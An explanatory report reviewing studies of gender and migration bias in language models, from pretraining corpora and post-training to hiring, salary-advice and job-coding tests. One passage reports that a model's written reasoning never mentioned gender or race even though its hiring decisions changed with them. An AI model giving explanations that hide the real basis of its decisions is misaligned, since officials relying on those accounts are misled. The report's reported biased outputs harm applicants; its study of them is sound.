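They checked this against the corpus with pointwise mutual information, the measure of co-occurrence described earlier. For each sentence pair, they calculated whether the group word occurs more often near the stereotyped word or near its alternative in a sample of the training text. The untrained model's choices had no positive relationship to these figures. From step 2,000 onwards, the model tended to favour the stereotype in the pairs where the corpus did too, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. The same happened in Pythia, another open model family with its own corpus.

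This is good evidence that the model's associations track its training text, but it is still a correlation. A stereotype common in the sampled sentences is probably common in many other forms across the corpus, and the calculation cannot show which passages the model learned it from.

### Changing the text

An experiment can get closer to a cause by changing only the corpus. Yahia and colleagues used 25 models from the DataDecide project that differ only in their mixture of pretraining text. Each model has about one billion parameters and was pretrained on 100 billion tokens. Across the models, the overall CrowS-Pairs score ranged from 52.0 to 59.8 per cent, and the gender score from 55.0 to 66.6 per cent.

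Some of this variation is due to chance. Ten Pythia models trained on the same corpus, differing only in their random starting values and the order of the text, had gender scores ranging from 56.9 to 61.3 per cent. Their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance, a category based on only 72 pairs, varied by 19 points. The comparison included only one training run for each DataDecide mixture, so a difference of two or three points between mixtures may also be due to chance.

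People often blame Reddit, a discussion site, for offensive model output. Removing it from the Dolma mixture brought the gender score closer to 50 per cent on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. The overall scores barely changed, from 56.2 to 56.3 on one and from 61.0 to 60.4 on the other. Reddit may contribute to gender bias in this corpus, but removing it would have almost no effect on social bias in general.

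Filtering for quality produced larger differences. Keeping the top tenth of documents by an automatic quality rating raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points on one web corpus and lowered it by 1.9 on another. Keeping only the top 3 per cent of a web corpus by a rating of educational value produced the lowest score of all 25 mixtures, 52.0 per cent, compared with 59.2 for the unfiltered version. This difference of 7 points is larger than the whole spread among the ten Pythia models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On StereoSet the same filter lowered the score by only 2 points, which suggests that the size of the benefit depends heavily on the test.

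Mixing two corpora can also produce a higher bias score than either corpus produces alone. A model trained on three parts DCLM-Baseline to one part Dolma scored 63.5 per cent on StereoSet, compared with 61.9 and 61.0 for models trained on just one of the two. A developer therefore cannot predict a model's bias by averaging the biases of its sources.

### Looking inside the model

Yahia and colleagues also wanted to know whether post-training changes the internal process behind a stereotyped preference. They used activation patching, a technique that replaces part of a model's internal calculation and measures what happens. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. For a sentence such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", and its counterpart with "diligent", the method has three steps:

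1. Run the model normally, save all the internal numbers, and record how much more probable the stereotyped sentence is.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers for "Italy", so that the model can no longer properly identify the group. The preference for the stereotype usually shrinks.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved numbers at one position in one layer. If the preference returns, that position contributes to the bias.

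In OLMo 2 1B before post-training, the average gender preference in the normal run was 0.241, measured as a difference in log-probability per token. Noise reduced it by 0.096, to 0.145. Restoring the numbers for the group word in the first layer raised it to about 0.212, recovering 70 per cent of the loss.

The noise removed only about 40 per cent of the original preference. Some information about the group word may have survived, but part of the preference probably has little to do with the group, because a word like "lazy" can be more common than "diligent" in any sentence. Raw scores on such sentence pairs may therefore overstate how much a model associates the trait with the group.

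The researchers then compared three models (OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B) before and after post-training. The same positions and layers mattered in both versions. They also copied internal numbers from the base version into the post-trained version, and vice versa. For the group word in the first layer, the copied numbers restored the preference about as well as the model's own, differing by at most 0.024 on a scale where 1 is full recovery.

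The strength of the preference also changed little. For gender it rose by 8.1 per cent in OLMo 2 and 2.2 per cent in Qwen, and fell by 0.4 per cent in Llama. For race it fell by 2 to 4 per cent in all three models. Yahia and colleagues conclude that post-training largely preserves the biases from pretraining, and that developers should intervene during pretraining.

The same study also found that each assistant's parameters were almost identical to those of its base model, with a median cosine similarity between 0.987 and 0.9999. This makes the success of the transplants less surprising, since internal numbers copied from one version would probably work in the other on almost any topic. Yet those small parameter differences turned the base model into an assistant, so they can change behaviour considerably.

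### Why two studies disagree about post-training

Thaler and colleagues found that women's share of a model's texts rose by almost 36 percentage points between the base model and the final assistant. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotyped preferences barely changed. The two studies used different models, but they also measured different things, so both results could hold for the same model.

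Suppose a base model portrays 10 per cent of electricians and 60 per cent of nurses as women, and post-training raises these shares to 30 and 85 per cent. The average share of women rises by 22.5 points, which is a large change in what users read. But the gap between the two occupations barely changes, from 50 points to 55, so the model still associates nursing with women about as strongly as before. The stereotype score rises only from 0.25 to 0.275.

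The sentence pairs in the patching experiment measure the association but barely detect the general shift. Both sentences in a pair have the same subject, such as "girl", so a model can write about girls more often without changing its answer. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, a multiple-choice test, but their smaller models kept choosing the same answer letter regardless of the question. This produced bias scores near zero, which are weak evidence about the models' bias. The study's results therefore provide little evidence about what the models would write for a user.

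*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* supports this explanation with a newer model, Olmo 3. In the paper's story-writing test, the odds that the model would choose a female character were 2.31 times those of the base model after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Odds 3.14 times as high would raise the share of female characters in an occupation from 20 per cent in the base model to 44 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 3 per cent.

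Occupation affected a character's gender far more than the training stage did. The odds of a female character were over a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter. So post-training made women more common in the stories, but the occupational stereotypes persisted, as in the invented example.

The base version of Olmo 3 already wrote about women more often than their share of the United States workforce for nearly all of 84 occupations, whereas the older OLMo 7B under-represented them. The reason for the difference is unknown because the study did not count occupations in Olmo 3's pretraining text, but the result shows that base models do not always skew male.

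The base model also received a different prompt from the later versions, as in the work by Thaler and colleagues. Comparing only the later stages avoids this problem, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a steady rise. The 95 per cent range is 1.72 to 3.11 after the example answers and 2.14 to 4.62 at the end.

Post-training can also alter how a model writes about women when the prompt states the gender. It made the content of stories about men 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied, depending on the stage. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 after the first stage and not statistically significant after the later ones. Counting female characters or comparing ready-made sentences would not reveal this difference.

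A more direct test is to measure both the inside and the outputs of a model with the same prompts. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) did this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*. They gave each model neutral openings such as "My friend is a nurse" and recorded whether the continuation described a woman or a man. For the same openings, they calculated how far the model's internal numbers pointed in a "gender direction" derived from pairs such as "woman" and "man".

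Occupations more strongly associated with women inside the models also tended to have more female continuations. To test whether the link was causal, the researchers removed the gender direction while the models generated text, and they report that this direction contributed to the gendered output. They then trained the models on more than 12,000 examples designed to reduce gender bias. The bias in the outputs fell, but the internal associations remained measurable, and an instruction to describe the person as people would have in the 1950s brought the stereotypes back. The improvement on structured tests also did not necessarily carry over to writing stories.

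These results fit the view that post-training mostly changes which associations reach the output. They are an imperfect test of the disagreement, because Bouchouchi and colleagues started from finished assistants and trained them specifically against gender bias, which ordinary post-training does not do. Their 1950s instruction is also an explicit request for stereotypes, which a model with no gender bias could follow using historical information.

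The relationship between internal associations and outputs also varies between models. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared the two for stereotypes about women and found the closest match in the chat version of Llama 2, with a correlation of 0.55. If post-training mainly hid associations, the match should be weaker there. However, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that an association inside a model need not determine its answer when the prompt contains stronger, legitimate evidence.

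Evidence from larger models suggests that the form of the question also matters. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 3 70B on bias about race. On explicit questions, 49.6 per cent of the base model's answers were biased against Black people, compared with 8.1 per cent of the assistant's. On indirect word-association tasks, the assistant was more likely than the base model to link "black" with guilt and weapons. The paper's explanation is that the assistant treats "black" in an ambiguous prompt as a colour, so its training against racism has no effect.

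*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports a similar split in commercial models, where safety training suppresses bias mainly on tasks that look like bias tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the stereotyped answer 15.6 per cent of the time in a question-answering task, while Grok 4.1 averaged more than 82 per cent across all tasks. Grok is also a finished assistant, although the paper treats it as an example of a model without such training. Without its base version, nobody outside the company can tell what post-training did to it.

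The disagreement matters to public authorities because a model that passes a questionnaire about stereotypes may still produce them when it drafts a letter or summarises a file, since those tasks do not resemble the questionnaire.

### When the input overrides the training text

Research on speech translation shows that a model does not always simply repeat the frequencies in its training data. English "I have become a student" does not reveal the speaker's gender, but Italian requires a choice between *diventata* for a woman and *diventato* for a man. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. The systems had learned from a single public dataset, so the researchers could count how often each form occurred in it.

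On average, the masculine form made up 68 to 71 per cent of occurrences of the words in the test. The main system sometimes chose the rarer form of a word, which a system that copied the frequency of each word would never do. Of the feminine forms it produced, 88 per cent in Spanish, 86 per cent in French and 92 per cent in Italian were rarer in the training data than their masculine equivalents.

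The system used the speaker's voice to choose the gender in its translation. Conti and colleagues covered up small parts of the recording and checked when the translation switched gender. The word "I" often mattered most, because it is gender-neutral in writing but carries the sound of the speaker's voice when spoken. The information about gender was spread across many frequencies, although earlier researchers had assumed it was concentrated in pitch.

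The researchers replaced the audio information with zeros to test how the system would behave without a voice. The remaining part, which predicts each word from the previous ones, gave the masculine form an average probability of 74 to 81 per cent. That is higher than the form's share of the training data, so this part amplified the skew. The masculine *diventato* had a 57 per cent share in the data but a probability of 85 per cent without audio. Given a recording of a woman, the full system still gave the feminine *diventata* a probability of 99 per cent.

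The counter-example is limited. The masculine form is more common for most of these words, so almost any feminine translation counts as the rarer form. The figures of 86 to 92 per cent show that the voice can override the training data, but the data may still have an influence. The main system was also less accurate on feminine words, choosing the right form for 77 to 81 per cent of them, compared with 91 to 94 per cent of masculine words.

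A second type of system got 39 to 50 per cent of the feminine words right. It relied more on its predictions without audio, although those had a weaker masculine preference (63 to 64 per cent) than its training data. A system therefore does not always amplify the skew in its training data, and one with a weaker default can still make more mistakes if it uses the input poorly.

Something similar may happen with written text. When a case file doesn't state an electrician's gender, a model may be more likely to assume the gender typical of electricians in its training data than when the file says the applicant is a woman. However, Conti and colleagues did not test written prompts, and speech translation systems are smaller and more specialised than chatbots.

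### Nationality instead of migration

Thaler and colleagues studied only gender, and the story-writing test with Olmo 3 also covered only gender. The closest this work comes to migration is the 216 sentence pairs about nationality in CrowS-Pairs. In OLMo 2 1B, the nationality score rose by almost 15 points during pretraining, more than the gender score, but it started at only 38 per cent and so ended pretraining just above an even split. It rose by another 5 points between the end of training on selected text and the finished assistant.

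The later increase of 5 points corresponds to ten of the 216 sentence pairs. With that many pairs, the margin of error on a single score is about 7 points in either direction, so the increase is at most a hint that post-training can strengthen stereotypes about nationality. The score also varied with the training run, by 9 points among the ten Pythia models that shared a corpus, and with the training text, by 10 points across the 25 mixtures.

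As with the corpus counts, nationality only partly overlaps with migration background. The benchmark is in English, less than 2 per cent of Dolma is in other languages, and the largest model that Yahia and colleagues tested has 13 billion parameters. To find out how a German-language model acquires its associations with *Migrationshintergrund*, researchers would need an open German corpus, checkpoints from a model trained on it, and sentence pairs written to test those associations.

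## Controlled tests of what models say about women and men

An association inside a model affects a citizen only if it changes an answer. Matched-pair tests for gender bias check this by comparing the model's answers to prompts that differ only in a name, a pronoun or the ending of a job title. In these tests, models still describe women and men in fairly traditional terms, but most recent models slightly favour women when assessing job applicants with the same qualifications.

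### Younger women and older men

Most stereotypes are hard to compare with reality because they concern traits that nobody can measure, such as how caring women are. Age can be measured, so Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied it in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, published in *Nature*. United States census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men, but in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women were younger. Among celebrities whose ages are public, the gap was 6.5 years on the film site IMDb and 3.3 years on Wikipedia. Some of this probably reflects whom the film industry hires, but the pattern also appeared in image searches for ordinary occupations.

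Researchers placed 3,495 terms for people, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", on one scale from female to male and another from young to old. They based the placements on the numbers that GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, uses to represent words. The two scales correlated at 0.87, so terms closer to the male end also tended to be closer to the old end. Eight other language models gave similar results.

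To see whether this affects what a chatbot writes, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés in June 2024. The résumés covered 54 occupations and used female and male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. Résumés written without a name or gender fell in between.

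The model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women, by about 0.04 points per year, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men scored highest, although young women scored higher than young men. This second step is not a matched-pair test, because the model had already written different résumés for women and men. The scores therefore do not separate the effect of the name from the effect of the invented work history.

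A job centre that used a model to draft a CV from a few notes would run the same risk, because the model might fill gaps in a woman's history with fewer years of work than it would give a man. If the notes included a complete list of jobs and dates, the model would have much less to fill in.

### The same jobs, different adjectives

A newer model, GPT-5, suggested similar careers for women and men but described the two groups differently. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, March 2026) tested the model on profiles of 24 fictitious Italian graduates under 35, half of them women. Each profile gave the person's gender, age, field and level of experience. The researchers submitted every profile three times and asked for a suitable job, an industry and three adjectives describing the person, which produced 72 answers.

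Neither the jobs (p = 0.27) nor the industries (p = 0.38) differed significantly by gender. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if gender had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The adjectives did differ (p = 0.002):

| Type of adjective | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Relational and emotional ("empathetic", "supportive") | 27 | 11 |
| Leadership and influence ("persuasive", "ambitious") | 13 | 25 |
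| Practical and reliable ("determined", "experienced") | 21 | 37 |

The study was too small to show that GPT-5 recommends jobs fairly. With 36 answers for each gender, a test would miss a real difference between 30 and 50 per cent more than half the time. The result for adjectives is also less certain than its p-value suggests, because the calculation treats every adjective as independent, although each answer contained three adjectives and each profile received three answers.

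*Job Unfair* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2025) makes the difference in language more credible. In the study, nine open models completed sentences about 436 occupations in English and 813 in Italian, and two people annotated 4,500 of the texts by hand. The researchers concluded that models reflect gender biases in both languages even after post-training. The models also struggled with gender-neutral wording, especially in Italian.

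In a job centre, such adjectives could end up in a profile that an adviser reads before choosing vacancies. Ullasci and colleagues did not test whether advisers choose different vacancies for a person described as "empathetic" than for one described as "determined".

### Gender cues that describe nobody

A detail can change a model's guess about someone's gender even when it gives no information about that person. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this on eight small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 124 concepts with a stereotyped gender, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store. For example, the direct version of a prompt described someone shopping at the cosmetics store, while the indirect version described someone only walking past it. The models then had to state the person's likely gender.

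The models answered "female" 14.2 per cent of the time when the prompt said only that someone was walking down the street, or something equally neutral, and 34.8 per cent of the time when a female-associated concept was nearby. Across all female and male concepts, the indirect version shifted answers towards the stereotype 73 per cent as much as the direct version did.

The indirect version gives no grounds for inferring gender, because anyone can walk past a shop, whereas the direct version arguably supports a rough inference, since more women than men shop for cosmetics. Chen and colleagues attribute the shift to semantic leakage, in which a word in the prompt makes related words more likely in the answer even where that word is irrelevant. In another test, they told the models that Henry likes koalas and then asked for Michael's favourite food. All nine models tended to give answers closer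 in meaning to "koala" than they did without the sentence about Henry.

Deleting names and pronouns from a case file may therefore leave some gender cues in place, including details about a neighbour or the street. The size of the effect in real files is unknown. Chen and colleagues used very short English prompts and asked for a guess about gender, which an official would rarely do. A long file contains many cues, which may cancel each other out.

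### Coding German job titles

Survey institutes and statistical offices have to convert people's own descriptions of their work into standard codes. Germany's classification of occupations, KldB 2010, has 1,286 codes. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter tested whether language models suggest the same codes for the masculine and feminine forms of a job title.

The test used five embedding models, which convert text into a list of numbers but do not generate text. The software converts a job title such as *Lehrerin* (female teacher), compares the result with the official text for every code, and returns the five closest matches. The test covered 39 job titles that had occurred in both masculine and feminine forms in a German telephone survey.

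Between 54 and 82 per cent of the pairs received at least one different suggestion, depending on the model and which parts of the official text it used. *Autor* (male author) and *Autorin* (female author) received the same first suggestion, but three of the five differed. The list for *Autor* included composer and publishing manager, while the list for *Autorin* included editor and notary.

These percentages overstate the practical effect, because a pair counts as different even if only one of the five suggestions changes. It matters more whether the correct code is on the list. OpenAI's model included it in about 62 per cent of cases on average and did better on feminine titles. Its largest gap was 72 per cent of feminine titles (28) against 54 per cent of masculine ones (21), the widest among 35 combinations of model and official text. IBM's model was mostly balanced, but in one setting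 it did better on masculine titles, by 64 to 49 per cent. The study shows that a word's ending affects the result when it should not, but not that women are consistently worse off.

It also lacks a comparison with changes unrelated to gender, such as a spelling mistake. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), which tested models for hiring, found that systems that search applications can react about as strongly to such changes as to a change of gender or race. Some of the differences between *Autor* and *Autorin* may also come from a general sensitivity to small changes in the text. In that case, the two authors would still get different lists, but balancing the training text for gender might not fix the problem.

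Coding errors that depend on gender can distort statistics even if they are rare. Suppose 100 women and 100 men do the same job, and a system codes 30 of the women under a neighbouring occupation. The statistics would then show the job as 41 per cent female instead of 50 per cent. If the neighbouring occupation paid less, researchers comparing wages would also attribute part of any pay gap to women's choice of occupation.

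If a job centre matched people to vacancies by code and staff accepted the first plausible suggestion, the error could lead to two jobseekers with the same experience seeing different vacancies because one's job title ends in *-in*. Kononykhina and colleagues did not test job placement, so this risk is unconfirmed.

### Hiring tests in which women do better

Web text associates men with careers, so one might expect models to prefer male applicants. Most recent tests have found the opposite.

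In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, first released in May 2025, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a woman's name and one with a man's. Each model chose the better candidate, then chose again after the names were swapped. A model that judged only the content of the CVs would choose the same CV both times, and so would choose a woman exactly half the time. Across 70 professions and about 30,700 decisions, the models chose the woman in 56.9 per cent of cases, and all 22 favoured women. The share of pairs in which a model chose the woman both times was about 14 percentage points higher than the share in which it chose the man both times.

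Adding a line stating the candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9 per cent. The gap disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and balanced the labels between women and men, so the names must have caused it. The order of the CVs mattered more than gender, and the models chose the first one 63.5 per cent of the time.

When the same models rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, the women's advantage almost vanished (0.09 standard deviations). Rounding may partly explain this. If a model's underlying estimates were 8.3 for Anna and 8.2 for Paul, it would give both an 8 but choose Anna in a direct comparison.

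Gaps also tend to be small when models decide on one applicant at a time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 13 models whether to invite applicants for a phone interview. Each model assessed applicants from 48,048 female-male pairs, using real United States job advertisements. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten later models favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two had no significant gap.

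A model with no average gap between women and men can still treat the two applicants in many pairs differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two models without a gap, gave an interview to only the man in 1,873 pairs and to only the woman in 1,886. The decision differed in almost 8 per cent of pairs, but the differences cancelled out in the average. Some of them may be due to particular names rather than gender, though the effect on the rejected applicant is much the same.

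The preference for women also appears outside the English-speaking world. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models rate 60 Japanese résumés under 12 pairs of names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and removing the name eliminated nearly all the difference. The gap was significant for four of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not for Llama 3.3.

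Tests disagree on whether models favour women or men. The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring, study finds* (2025) describes a study of Indian job advertisements in which most of the open models steered equally qualified women towards lower-paid work. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, researchers summarise their own experiment with five leading models, which found an advantage for women but a disadvantage for Black men. Averaging results across all men can therefore hide large differences between groups of men.

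A model can also favour women and still stereotype them. In Rozado's test, the preference for women was stronger in professions that already employ more women (a correlation of 0.48). Suppose a model chooses the woman 60 per cent of the time for nursing jobs and 51 per cent of the time for carpentry. It favours women in both, but still directs them mainly towards nursing. This could partly explain why the Indian result differs from the others, because comparing wages across jobs will reveal the stereotyping, while comparing applicants for the same job will mostly reveal the preference.

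### Does post-training explain the preference?

The usual explanation is that pretraining text favours men and developers overcorrect when they train their assistants not to discriminate against women. Gao and colleagues consider their results consistent with this. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 favoured men, GPT-4o mini favoured women by 1.85 points a year later, and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap in 2026. Hoffstedde and colleagues also cite overcorrection as a possible cause.

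The explanation is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that post-training made female characters much more common in OLMo's texts. But the evidence from hiring is limited, because Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, and OpenAI may have changed its models' pretraining text and size as well as their post-training. The preference could also come from the pretraining text, since some research that Guilbeault and colleagues cite found that human employers increasingly favour women. Rozado does not settle on a cause.

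A better test would run the same hiring task on every saved stage of an open model. If the base model favoured men and the preference reversed after post-training, the case for overcorrection would be much stronger.

### How a realistic prompt changes the result

Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that a model can look nearly neutral in a simple test and favour women in a more realistic one. They used up to 120 real résumés from information technology and changed the names and pronouns. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. The simple prompt contained little beyond the task and the résumé, while the realistic one added the employer's name, the location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page.

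The table shows how many percentage points more often each model recommended interviewing women than men, averaged over four instructions against discrimination. The company in the longer prompt is Meta.

| Model | Short prompt | With company description |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 |
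| Gemma 3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The size of the effect varied a lot with the model and the wording of the instruction. Gemma 2 hardly changed, and GPT-4o already favoured women in the short version. With the company description, Mistral's gap ranged from 3.7 to 11.3 points across the four instructions.

Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity that came from Meta's careers page, which was an obvious possible cause of the preference. The preference persisted at a similar size in all three commercial models.

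The number of borderline candidates may be a better explanation. Mistral recommended 87 per cent of applicants in the short test but only 40 per cent with the company description. A slight preference changes a decision only when the applicant is close to the cut-off, and a model that accepts almost everyone has few such cases. In another test, in which the models wrote down their reasoning first, telling them to accept only about the top tenth of candidates also raised the gap, from 1 point to nearly 8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from about 4 to nearly 8 for GPT-4o. Borderline cases cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Gemma 2's acceptance rate also fell, from 95 to 80 per cent, without much of a gap developing.

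This matters for job centres because they often have fewer training places than applicants. If the model approves nearly everyone in a test, researchers learn little about how it ranks people for the last few places.

### Why a benchmark and a task can disagree

A bias benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. A model may do well on it only because the questions are recognisably about bias, as with the explicit and indirect questions about race described earlier.

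Benchmarks also often allow the answer "unknown", which a model can give when asked whether Anna or Paul is the better engineer without any other information about them. But a task such as filling one vacancy from their two CVs requires a choice, so a slight preference can decide the result.

The two may also measure different things. Based on the same 72 answers, GPT-5 would have passed a test of job titles and failed a test of adjectives. Karvonen and Marks conclude that current benchmarks can mislead, and their results support this, but their own test is also simplified. It usually included no detailed job description, and a model's decision did not depend on who else had applied.

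### What the tests leave open about a service in use

These tests measure a model under particular instructions, and the results may differ in a public service. A municipality adds its own instructions and documents, an official may change the outcome, and the provider can replace the model. Ullasci and colleagues used ChatGPT's website with its default settings, so the same model might answer differently in a job centre's software. A result from hiring also does not necessarily apply to other tasks, such as giving salary advice or summarising care records.

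Real applicants differ in more than their names. Women and men may describe the same experience differently, and a matched-pair test deliberately removes that difference. A system could pass the test and still disadvantage people who write modestly about themselves. The test would also miss anyone who gave up before submitting an application.

Reading a model's explanations is a poor substitute for testing the service itself. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, the model accepted a résumé from "Tamika Williams", and the explanation was that her skills from government work were transferable. It rejected the same résumé from "Todd Baker", and part of the explanation was that his experience was mostly in government and the military. An official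 who saw only one of these explanations would have had no reason to question it.

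## Controlled tests of what models say about migrants and their descendants

No pronoun or word ending marks a migration background, so researchers who test models for bias about migration have to indicate a person's origin through a label, a name, a nationality or a way of writing. Their choice affects the result. Models have reacted clearly to labels such as "refugee" and to non-standard language, while names and nationalities have had smaller and less consistent effects.

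### The signal can matter more than the group

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a first name, an explicit label or a record of earlier chats. For Black users, they also rewrote the requests in African American English. They measured how much each signal changed the answer from the one given to the same request without it.

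Different lists of names for the same group shifted the answers in almost the same way (correlation 0.99). The shifts from names and explicit labels were less closely correlated (0.84), and those from dialect correlated only loosely with those from the other signals (0.49). Shifts were more similar for Black and White users identified by the same type of signal (0.98) than for users of the same group identified by different types (0.66). This is probably partly because any extra line about the user can change an answer. But the type of signal also affected the comparison between groups. GPT-5.2's legal advice favoured Black users with some signals and White users with others.

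The study covers only the United States and does not test migration, but the signals of migration differ from one another at least as much. A passport indicates legal status, a surname indicates family history, and a spelling mistake may only indicate that the writer was in a hurry.

### Expatriates, migrants and refugees asking about pay

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest signal of migration background, a label. It compared "expatriate", "migrant" and "refugee", which can all apply to the same person, as well as women with men, and Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people. The five models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3.1 8B. The salary results cover only the first four.

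In the salary test, a user described themselves with a label, as in "I am a refugee", and asked what yearly salary to request for a job in Denver, Colorado. The job was always a junior or senior "specialist" position in one of five fields, such as medicine or law. The model had to reply with only a dollar amount, and it answered each version of the question 30 times.

The models often advised women to ask for substantially lower salaries than men. They tended to suggest higher salaries for expatriates and lower ones for refugees. Of 400 comparisons between two labels, 111 showed statistically significant differences, when about 20 would be expected by chance. The share of significant differences ranged from 21 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 34 per cent for Mixtral. The total mostly reflects ethnicity, because only 120 comparisons were between migration labels and 40 between women and men.

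The result for women may be consistent with the hiring tests, even though most recent models slightly favoured women in those tests. Both the models and the task were different, and a model can favour a woman when it chooses between two applicants and still advise her to ask for less money.

A refugee who follows the model's advice starts the negotiation at a lower figure than an expatriate applying for the same job. A model that predicts what employers would offer might give a refugee a lower figure without making a factual error, because "expatriate" usually refers to a professional who moved for a job, while "refugee" may suggest someone whose qualifications employers don't recognise. But the user asked what to request, for a job with a stated field and level.

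Giving models a label such as "You are a migrant" had almost no effect on their performance on knowledge tests. The researchers gave each model 1,800 multiple-choice questions on 18 subjects. Only 5 of 720 comparisons were statistically significant, and only 2 remained so after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The most likely reason is that a physics question has one correct answer, which has nothing to do with migration. The salary question has no correct answer in the prompt, so the model has to estimate a figure, and the label is one of the few details it can use. The tests also differed in that the label described the model in the knowledge test and the user in the salary test. The knowledge test could also easily miss a difference of a few points, because it had only 100 questions per subject, each answered once.

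Another of their experiments shows that a model can be biased even when a question has a correct answer. A user stated their sex and answered a knowledge question, and the model judged whether the answer was right. Wherever the difference was significant, the model accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers did not repeat this test with the migration labels.

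Few people mention their migration status when they ask about pay. Sorokovikova and colleagues argue that an assistant with a memory may have stored it from an earlier chat, so someone who asked about an asylum application in March could get a lower salary suggestion in June. They did not test this. In the closest evidence, Tonneau and colleagues added earlier chats to their prompts and found little or no average gap between Black and White users. But an asylum application is a much more explicit clue than most of what people discuss in chats.

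### Immigrants as characters in stories

The salary study used English prompts and models from 2024. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) found that newer models still produce stereotypes about immigrants when they write freely. The researchers collected about 650,000 short stories in ten languages from 23 recent models. Each prompt specified a situation, such as a job interview, and one characteristic of the main character, such as immigration status. Other language models then recorded which characteristics each story had added.

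The researchers kept an association only if it was statistically significant and the added characteristic was at least twice as common among the group's characters as among all characters. For example, if 10 per cent of all characters had little schooling but 30 per cent of immigrant characters did, the association would have a strength of 3, above the minimum of 2. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom then rated how harmful the associations were.

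Every model produced at least 20 associations that the panel considered harmful, and the worst produced 45. In English, the models commonly portrayed Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. When the models rated the harm themselves, they rated stereotypes about immigration status as less harmful than the panel did, and those about gender as more harmful. The differences were small, at most about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Still, a developer that uses a language model to screen texts for stereotypes may miss more about immigrants than about women.

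### When only the name differs

A name is a weaker signal than a label, but almost every file in a public office contains one. *Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2023) reports an early large test of GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. The model is now obsolete, but the test's design is still useful because it resembles the work of a job centre.

Lippens took 1,920 vacancies from the public employment agency of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. For each one, he created 18 CVs, one for a woman and one for a man from each of nine groups, which made 34,560 combinations of vacancy and CV. Every applicant was a Belgian citizen with a suitable degree and experience, so only the name signalled origin. The model rated how likely it would be to invite each applicant to an interview, on a scale from 1 to 100.

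Applicants with Dutch names had the highest average score, 67.6. The table shows how much lower the other groups scored on average, and how many invitations each would get for every 100 for applicants with Dutch names if an employer required a score of at least 75.

| Names | Points below Dutch names | Invitations per 100 for Dutch names |
|---|---|---|
| White American | 0.96 | 93 |
| Arab | 1.41 | 85 |
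| Central African | 1.55 | 86 |
| Hispanic | 1.63 | 83 |
| Turkish | 1.75 | 86 |
| Black American | 1.84 | 84 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 81 |
| Eastern European | 2.42 | 83 |

A cut-off score turns a small gap of one or two points into a larger difference in outcomes. The model gave exactly 70 points to 42 per cent of applicants, so with a cut-off of 75, applicants from a group that scores above 70 slightly less often are less likely to get an interview. Overall, 18.8 per cent of applicants with Dutch names would pass, compared with 16.0 per cent of the others.

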